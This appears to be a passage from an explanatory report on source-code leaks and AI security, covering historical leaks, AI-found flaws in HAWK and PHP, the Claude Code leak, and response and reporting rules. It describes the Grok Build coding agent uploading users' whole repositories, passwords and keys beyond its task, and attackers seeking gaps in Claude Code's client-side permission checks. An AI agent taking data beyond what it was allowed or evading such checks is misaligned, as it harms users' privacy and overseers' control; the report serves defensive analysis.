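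Two days after the white paper, Symantec released a patch for several flaws, the worst of which let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. Symantec (2012) credits two outside researchers, Tal Zeltzer and Edward Torkington, with reporting the worst flaws and coordinating with the company while it fixed them. That work had probably begun before the white paper, so the timing of the patch doesn't show that someone found the flaws in the stolen source. On the day of the patch, Zdrnja (2012) also wrote in *pcAnywhere users* that, as far as anyone knew, only a list of file names had become public.

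The documented harm from the theft was therefore mostly disruption to people who switched off or shielded a product they relied on. What the thieves did with the code between 2006 and 2012 is unknown, and customers had no reason to take precautions during those years.

### F5, 2025

F5 makes BIG-IP, a line of products that large organisations put in front of their applications to direct traffic and control access. The company learned on 9 August 2025 that hackers working for a government had broken into its systems, according to a securities filing quoted in Security Affairs' *A sophisticated nation-state actor breached F5 systems, stealing BIG-IP source code*. The hackers had taken part of the BIG-IP source code, along with information about unannounced flaws that F5 was still working on.

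F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October and released fixes. The same day, CISA issued an emergency directive warning that the source code could give the hackers "a technical advantage" in finding flaws, as quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). A week later, F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) reported 24,000 downloads of the new releases and no evidence that anyone was exploiting the flaws described in the stolen files. Two outside companies had checked that the hackers had not altered the source code, and F5 planned to start paying researchers who reported flaws.

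In March 2026, F5 found that attackers could run code using CVE-2025-53521, one of the flaws it had fixed the previous October. The company had believed the flaw could only disrupt the product. It raised the severity score to 9.8 out of 10 and confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that CISA gave US agencies until 30 March to deal with it. The October fix worked, but some customers may have postponed installing it because the original description made the flaw sound less serious.

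It is not clear how the attackers learned of this flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53521* lists the flaw as discovered internally by F5, and F5 says its October updates fixed serious flaws described in the stolen information. The hackers could therefore have read about it in F5's own notes without searching the source code. But anyone could also have found it by comparing the product before and after the October update, or by working from the public advisory.

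The date of the first attack would help distinguish these explanations, but F5's advisory does not give it. An attack before 15 October would suggest that the attacker used the stolen files, although somebody could have found the flaw independently. A later attack could have come from anyone who had the update.

| Case | What escaped | First related flaw or attack | Developer's response | Link to the source code |
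|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 2004 | A small part of the code | Attack on Internet Explorer, under investigation four days after the news | Legal warnings and advice to upgrade | Someone allegedly found the flaw in the source, but newer versions had a fix |
| pcAnywhere, 2012 | Code stolen in 2006 | Flaws patched two days after the white paper | Advice to uninstall, patches and free upgrades | None shown; outside researchers reported the worst flaws |
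| F5 BIG-IP, 2025 | Part of the code and notes on unannounced flaws | Attacks confirmed in March 2026, five months after the news | Patches, outside reviews and a planned reward scheme | Possible, but the stolen notes or the patch could also explain the attacks |

### Leaks that came to little

The people who stole the pcAnywhere code also took code for much better-known Norton products. Redmondmag's *Disabling Remote PC Software* (2012) says the loss of the Norton code caused less alarm because Symantec had since overhauled those products, while pcAnywhere still used code similar to what the thieves had taken six years earlier.

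Claude Code is a more recent example. Its first exposure, in February 2025, had few visible consequences, and the exposed code soon went out of date.

Source code leaks that attackers never use are hard to find because nobody has much reason to write about them. Suppose 100 companies lose source code and attackers use it in ten cases. If journalists cover nine of those ten but only nine of the other 90, half of the leaks they cover will involve an attack, although the true rate is one in ten.

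The famous cases can also make leaks look safer than they are, because the most successful thefts could be missing from the record. A thief who steals code quietly and uses it sparingly may never be noticed. The Symantec theft took almost six years to become widely known, and F5's intruders were in its network for at least a year.

Another problem is that researchers find new flaws in large programs all the time. If they report several serious flaws in a product every year, one will probably turn up within months of any leak, whether or not anyone has read the source.

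### HAWK: two years of review and 60 hours of AI

In 2004, anyone looking for a flaw in the leaked Windows source code had to search 30,915 files largely by hand. AI systems can now do much of that kind of reading. Some of the best evidence of what they can find comes from two cases in 2026 in which the designers had published everything, so no stolen code was involved.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers wanted it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. They entered it in a NIST contest in which contestants publish their designs so that other experts can try to break them. HAWK survived two rounds over two years.

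According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they did not know whether finding one was feasible until Mythos did so.

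For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. At a million steps a second, that cuts the time from 585,000 years to about three days. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the intended strength but remove much of the scheme's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

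The researcher who supervised the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project. One AI agent dismissed the key idea as unworkable before another found a way to use it.

The HAWK result is strong, but Anthropic, which sells AI models, chose to publish it, and it does not show how often such searches succeed. Anthropic's second result was an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones but still completely impractical. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the blog Cryptography Engineering, describes the two results as very different in quality. Anthropic reports larger gains against weakened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent, but less than tenfold gains against the Salsa20 cipher and two hash functions. People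 had also broken candidates late in an earlier NIST contest, one of them in an hour on a laptop.

Publishing HAWK's design did no harm to users because nobody had deployed it. The designers could withdraw it without patching any computers.

### PHP: old code, new attack

PHP, a programming language whose source code is public, runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) describes two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that had been in PHP for more than a decade.

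According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer had already seen the first signs of one of these vulnerabilities in 2024 while fixing a different problem. Work on it repeatedly stalled because nobody could find a practical way to attack it and every proposed fix risked breaking something else. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

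On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began an audit of PHP as part of an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported a way to use a flaw in PHP to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The researchers had used AI tools to develop a working attack from a concern raised in 2024.

It is unclear how much of this the AI did. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif credited another researcher with first discovering the flaw and developing the attack. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says frontier AI found the flaw before attackers did. OpenAI may well be right, but a careful attacker could have exploited the flaw for years without anyone noticing.

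The foundation planned to release the fixes on 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread after it deleted the original. Early on 21 October, the software distributor Chainguard released the fix before everyone else. Attackers could then study the fix "in binary form", as the foundation put it, while most users were waiting for it. The foundation released its patches later that day.

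The source code was already public, but news leaked that it contained a serious flaw, followed by clues about where to look. Similarly, F5's notes on unannounced flaws were probably more useful to the thieves than an equal amount of ordinary source code. AI tools may reduce this difference by making it easier to search without a clue, but a good clue also lets an attacker focus the entire search on one part of the program.

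Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw attempted attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. At the end of the month, Whittaker judged that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted.

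Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. We can't tell from the limited damage, since the shutdowns and hurried updates were meant to limit it. The danger also continued after news coverage faded. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never be patched. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete.

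### Did early access help defenders?

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. One argument for restricting a model like this is that defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good.

PHP was one of the projects with early access. The foundation scanned the code with Mythos earlier in 2026 but does not say whether the scan caught the flaw behind PHP2Shell. Either the scan missed the flaw, in which case early access gave no protection against the most serious problem in the program, or it caught the flaw and the foundation, by its own account, still did not make it a priority until the reports of 11 August.

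Defenders did get a head start after those reports, with 70 days before word leaked and 71 before the fixes came out. HAWK's designers had between four and eight weeks, since Anthropic told them in June and published on 28 July. But these periods measure only how long people kept a known flaw quiet, not how far restricted access to Mythos put defenders ahead of attackers.

The PHP case also gives a reason to doubt that such a lead is reliable. Two teams reported the same flaw on the same day, after more than a decade with no known exploitation. If tools had become good enough to find it that summer, a criminal with similar tools might have found it too.

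Having people to check the results may matter as much as having the model. According to the PHP Foundation, PHP's security team published 15 CVE entries between 1 July and 21 October, and also had to check over 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier report or described something the team couldn't reproduce. Anthropic's Mythos found its AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

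### Does AI make secret source code more valuable?

AI helps people search source code, which makes a leak more useful to them. But it also helps them understand compiled programs, which contain machine instructions instead of readable source, so they have less need for a leak. The value of keeping source code secret depends on which of these tasks AI speeds up more.

Suppose that, without AI, an attacker needs 10,000 hours to find a flaw with the source and 50,000 without it, as in the earlier example based on Anderson's argument. Secrecy then delays the attacker by 40,000 hours. The speed-ups in this table are invented:

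| Effect of AI | Hours with source | Hours without source | Delay from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 hours |
| Both ten times faster | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 hours |
| Source 20 times faster, compiled code five times | 500 | 10,000 | 9,500 hours |
| Source ten times faster, compiled code 40 times | 1,000 | 1,250 | 250 hours |

In the third row, AI increases the relative advantage of having the source. An attacker without it takes 20 times as long as one who has it, up from five times. But the delay from keeping the source secret still falls from 40,000 hours to 9,500. With these starting figures, the delay shrinks whenever AI makes work on compiled code at least 25% faster, however much it speeds up work on source code. So a leak could give attackers a larger relative advantage than before, even though secrecy had been delaying them less.

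The real speed-ups are unknown. Phoenix Security used AI to search Claude Code with the leaked source, and Bustamante did so without it, but they used different models on different versions of the program, so their results can't be fairly compared. Bustamante's agent also worked on minified code, which preserves much more of the original than machine instructions do, so the hour it took is a poor guide to how long an agent would need with a compiled product such as BIG-IP.

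Anthropic says Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in "almost every piece of software we pointed it at", but that statement does not separate programs with public source code from those without. HAWK and PHP don't allow that comparison either, because their designs and code were already public. AI-assisted searches took 60 hours and 12 days to find serious weaknesses in them, though experts had been free to study the material for years. It is reasonable to infer that people would search a large leaked codebase just as quickly, but these cases don't show it directly.

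A fair test would give the same model the same programs in both forms, with the same budget and a known set of flaws to find. It would also count false alarms, because checking a hundred of them for every real flaw could use up much of the time a fast search saves an attacker.

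## Which risks fade, and what can a developer do about the rest?

A leaked copy can last indefinitely, but most of what it contains eventually loses its value. A password may be worthless within minutes, while a stolen model can run for years.

| Exposed material | Stays useful until | How long that might take |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The developer revokes them | Minutes, if someone acts at once |
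| Flaws in the code | Users install a fix | Days with automatic updates; indefinitely in an unmaintained fork |
| Design patterns | The developer replaces the design | Months or years |
| Weights | People can get an equally good model elsewhere | About three months for a leading commercial model, judging by the gap in December 2026 |
| Training methods | Rivals find them independently | Probably months, if the leading companies are as close together as Ho and colleagues judged |

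A developer can on its own end the risk from a leaked key, but it needs its users' help to eliminate a flaw. How long stolen weights and training methods keep their value depends mostly on how fast other companies advance.

The added risk from leaked weights also fades once an equally capable open-weight model is available, because the leak then adds little to what criminals could do anyway. The stolen model itself is still as dangerous as it was on the first day. The risk from personal information in leaked logs may not fade at all, since a customer's medical history can be just as sensitive ten years later.

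### Does a new version mean a new design?

The leaked source came from Claude Code 2.1.88. By August, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues were testing Anthropic's models with versions 2.1.206 and 2.1.220 (*Permission Denied*, 2026), so anyone still working from the leaked source was at least 118 version numbers behind.

The version numbers show that Anthropic kept changing Claude Code, but not by how much. Programmers commonly raise the last part of a version number for small fixes, the middle part for new features and the first part for changes that break compatibility. Anthropic seems to raise the last part for larger changes too, so Claude Code may have received more than small fixes even though it was still at 2.1 in August. Davidovich and colleagues report that 2.1.219 was the first version to recognise a new model, Claude Opus 5, while 2.1.220 contained only reliability fixes.

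A design can therefore stay the same through many releases. Anthropic may have fixed dozens of mistakes since March and still check permissions in the same order. It could also change something important in a single release, as it did when it replaced the component behind the flaw that Adversa AI found.

Other coding agents give some idea of how fast designs change. When Barbaste and colleagues repeated their April study in July, they substantially revised three of their observations. They also found developers moving behaviour rules from the system prompt into configuration settings, which makes an old leaked prompt a less complete guide to a product. For Claude Code, they still had only the circulated copy of the source, so they couldn't measure how much Anthropic had changed it since.

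### How quickly do updates remove a flaw?

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that a developer releases a fix and half of the users who still lack it install it every three days. The share of users still exposed after t days is:

share exposed = 0.5^(t/3)

After fifteen days the number of exposed users has halved five times, which leaves one in 32, or about 3%. The last column of this table adds a group of users who never update:

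| Days since the fix | Exposed if everyone updates eventually | Exposed if 5% never update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 6 | 25% | 29% |
| 9 | 12.5% | 17% |
| 15 | 3% | 8% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

For a program with a million users, 3% is still about 31,000 people. But if everyone updates eventually, the average user is exposed for only about 4.3 days after the fix comes out. If the developer takes an extra week to write the fix, every user is exposed for that extra week, so a slow fix can do more harm than slow updates.

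By day 30, nearly all the remaining risk in the last column comes from people who will never update. The developer can protect some of them by refusing to serve old versions, as Anthropic did after one of the flaws that Cymulate found. This doesn't help people who use a fork with another company's model.

### Find out what escaped

A developer has to know what leaked before it can choose the right response. Venable advises companies to sort the material into four groups: copyrighted work, trade secrets, credentials and other security-sensitive material, and personal or regulated data. A company might send a takedown notice for copyrighted work, but if personal data leaked, it may have to notify the people affected.

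The search has to go beyond the leaked file. Claude Code's source map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, so withdrawing the package without closing the archive would have left the source available to anyone with the link. Venable also recommends checking whether prompts, test data, customers' configurations or other related material is exposed, and saving the logs before anyone cleans up. Those logs may show who downloaded the files, which the company can't reconstruct later.

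None of this should delay urgent work. If the leaked files might contain a key, revoking it immediately causes some inconvenience, but waiting to be sure could give a thief several more hours to use it.

### Revoke credentials

The next step is to revoke any leaked keys, because an attacker can try them straight away and needs no skill to use one that works. Finding a flaw in leaked code requires studying it first.

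xAI, the developer of the Grok models, was very slow to take this step in 2025. One of its employees had put a private key in a public GitHub repository. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed credentials, alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. xAI told it to submit the report through a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Within hours the repository was gone from GitHub.

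Deleting the repository alone wouldn't have been enough, because anyone who had copied the key could have kept using it until xAI revoked it.

The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, including some that were unreleased. GitGuardian thought xAI had trained some of the models further on data from SpaceX and Tesla. Someone with the key could have queried these models to try to extract that data, but the report doesn't describe any way to download the weights. KrebsOnSecurity gives no example of anyone misusing the key, and xAI did not answer its request for comment.

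The first warning went only to the employee whose key it was. A company can avoid depending on one person by having such alerts sent to its security team as well, and by issuing keys that expire. A key that expired after a week would have stopped working by 9 March, even if nobody had read the warning.

### Fix the flaws and warn users

Once the leaked keys no longer work, the most urgent remaining danger is usually flaws in software that people are still using. The developer's engineers should start with the flaws that the leak makes easiest to find, such as a check that a programmer
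marked in a comment as relying on an untested assumption.

Whoever tests the fixes should have the leaked material, since real attackers will have it. Tests run without that knowledge can mislead, as when some published defences did well against old attacks but failed against attacks adapted to them. Testers also need to try variations on the original attack, so that the developer doesn't release an incomplete fix, as PHP's developers did.

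Developers should warn users without waiting for the fixes. Criminals were offering malware as the leaked Claude Code source on the day of the leak, before Anthropic had fixed anything. Developers should tell users where to get the real program, that any "unlocked" version is fake or at least unsafe, and what to do if they have already run one. They can send takedown notices at the same time to make copies harder to find by accident.

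### Move enforcement off the client

Fixing individual flaws doesn't help with the ones nobody has found yet. Many of Claude Code's permission checks run in the harness on the customer's computer, and they work only if the harness correctly determines what a command will do. An attacker who has read the code can look for commands it misinterprets. A broader fix takes longer than a patch, but it can protect users from a whole group of these mistakes at once.

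A limit in the operating system applies to whatever the agent does, even if the harness has misread the command. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much such limits hinder coding agents by running 12 models, each in a coding agent, on 89 programming tasks under three sets of rules. Under the strictest set, the agent could reach only 205 approved internet domains, could write to only a few folders and had no administrator rights. Linux enforced the rules without informing the agent, so forbidden actions failed, and the same limits covered any program the agent started.

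Under the strictest rules, the success rates of all 12 models fell by 7 to 18 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under these rules, for instance because they required installing a program in a protected folder. Those seven tasks could account for up to about eight points of each model's drop. A company could avoid some of the loss by relaxing a rule when the work requires it.

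Harmless agents often ran into the limits. Of the 2,051 runs with complete records under the strictest rules, 675 included at least one blocked action. The researchers did not have anyone attack the agents, so their results show how often the limits block harmless agents, but not how well they would stop an intruder. The approved domains also included GitHub and large cloud services, where an attacker could have an account.

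Other controls belong on the provider's servers. The provider can recognise that fifty accounts are sending variations of the same harmful request, which an operating system can't do, even though it can stop an agent from deleting a file. Anyone who modifies a leaked harness still has to go through those servers to use the provider's model.

### Replace what cannot be patched

Some exposed parts have no patch. Replacing them comes last because it is slow, and the earlier steps reduce the danger in the meantime.

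If a leak reveals a weakness that a model has learned, the developer may have to retrain the model and rely on a filter in the meantime. If the weights have leaked, retraining does not change the leaked copy, but it can still protect the hosted service from attacks developed on that copy, provided the model changes enough.

A developer doesn't need to replace a design just because outsiders know it, but does need to replace a countermeasure that depends on secrecy, such as Claude Code's defence against distillation. There is no similar remedy for leaked algorithmic secrets, such as training methods, because the developer can't take back what rivals have learned.

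### Should the developer publish the code itself?

A developer whose source has leaked might consider publishing later versions openly. In July 2026 xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI, published the source of its coding agent, Grok Build, although that source had not leaked. It did so after customers discovered that the program was copying their code.

On 12 July, a researcher using the name Cereblab reported that Grok Build was uploading whole repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). One user who ran the program from his home folder said it had uploaded his password database and the keys he used to log in to other computers.

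The uploads stopped soon afterwards, without an update. CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* explains that the company had changed a setting on its servers, which it could in principle change back. Server-side control lets a provider protect every customer within minutes, but customers can't see the change or stop the provider from reversing it.

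Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, promised to delete the uploaded data. He also said the company would publish the code, after a security audit, to build trust, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*. SpaceXAI published the code on 15 July, three days after Cereblab's report, which left little time to audit such a large program.

SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) gives a different reason, calling publication "the most direct way to build toward a robust and reliable harness", and mentions neither the uploads nor an audit. The company was more open on X, where it acknowledged that it had kept data by default during the early test period, except from customers with a no-retention agreement. Given the timing, the uploads are the most likely reason for the release, though the company may also have wanted outside help with reliability.

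Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found that the published source still contained parts of the upload code but that one of its main functions now only returned an error. Anyone who builds the program from this source can confirm that. But nobody can tell from the source what SpaceXAI did with the data it had already collected. CyberInsider notes that the company had not said how many people were affected or exactly what it had taken, and advises users to replace any credentials in the uploaded code.

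Publishing helps security most when outsiders can report what they find and get it fixed. Daniel Vaughan's *Grok Build Goes Open Source* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI turned off the GitHub features for reporting problems and proposing changes. Researchers could still contact the company privately, but other users couldn't see those reports. The release also didn't include the code's change history, which researchers often use to find out when and why a flaw appeared. Within 48 hours people had made 655 forks, so SpaceXAI, like Anthropic, could not recall its code.

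Secrecy still gives a developer like Anthropic some protection. Its newer code takes longer to study than the leaked version, and competitors can't read about unreleased features. But secrecy has been a weak defence for both Grok Build and Claude Code. Cereblab exposed Grok Build's behaviour by watching its network traffic, and researchers had found flaws in Claude Code by studying the minified program. Secrecy also keeps honest researchers from examining the current source.

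On security grounds alone, the case for publishing a harness that has already leaked seems fairly good, provided the developer first removes credentials and unfinished features and has people ready to handle reports. OpenAI publishes Codex, which has about 950,000 lines of code, more than Grok Build's 845,000. The case is much weaker for publishing the filters and account monitoring on the provider's servers, because they benefit more from secrecy.

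### Preventing the next leak

The Claude Code leak would have been easy to catch before release. Venable recommends checking each package for source maps, debugging files, internal addresses, credentials and links to stored archives. A developer needs a separate check for these because ordinary tests detect malfunctions, and a program that includes its own source code still works. Even a simple list of permitted files would have blocked an unexpected source map.

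Keeping credentials out of code limits the damage when a check fails. A program can fetch a key from a separate store when it runs, so the key isn't in the files that leak. Giving each key as few permissions as possible would also have helped in the xAI case, where one key gave access to at least 60 private models.

Weights need a different kind of protection. In 2024 the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for them. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable governments. A company can use the levels to match its precautions to the thieves it expects. They don't help protect a harness, because every customer needs a copy of it.

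### What must developers report?

Two recent sets of rules require some AI developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents, but many leaks fall outside them.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

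Under the law, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The law separately covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore have the weights of its best model stolen and have no duty under this law to tell the state if nobody had yet been hurt and no such catastrophe had followed. The definition of a critical safety incident doesn't mention source code, system prompts or training methods.

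The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including later training. Kaplan put most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 below that threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a later clarification on Twitter that this included training after the initial stage. If so, the duty doesn't cover incidents involving those models, although the law encourages developers to report them voluntarily. One reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may still be above the threshold.

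The public can't obtain individual incident reports through public records requests, and even the versions state legislators see may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). California's first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the safety and security requirements of the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the act in another way. Enforcement by the European Commission starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

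The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets shorter reporting deadlines than California does for some incidents. A developer that has signed the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to require a report, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). For other serious harm, the deadline can be up to 15 days. The developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

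The two sets of rules would probably treat typical leaks as follows:

| Incident | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| A harness's source leaks by accident | No report required | Apparently no report required |
| Someone steals training methods | No report required | Unclear; depends on whether it counts as a serious breach |
| Someone steals weights, with no known harm | No report required | Probably within five days |
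| Someone steals weights and a person is injured as a result | Within 15 days, if the model is above the size limit | Within days, depending on the harm |

Other laws can still require companies to notify people if a leak includes personal data, and Venable notes that companies listed on a US stock exchange may have to disclose a serious incident to investors. These laws protect customers and shareholders, but they don't necessarily lead to warnings for other AI developers who might have the same weakness. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threats and incidents as the second-highest priority in AI security, after a national strategy to deter governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. They also ranked incident response plans as the third most cost-effective measure. Some of the researchers behind the rankings work for companies that sell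 AI security services, though RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.
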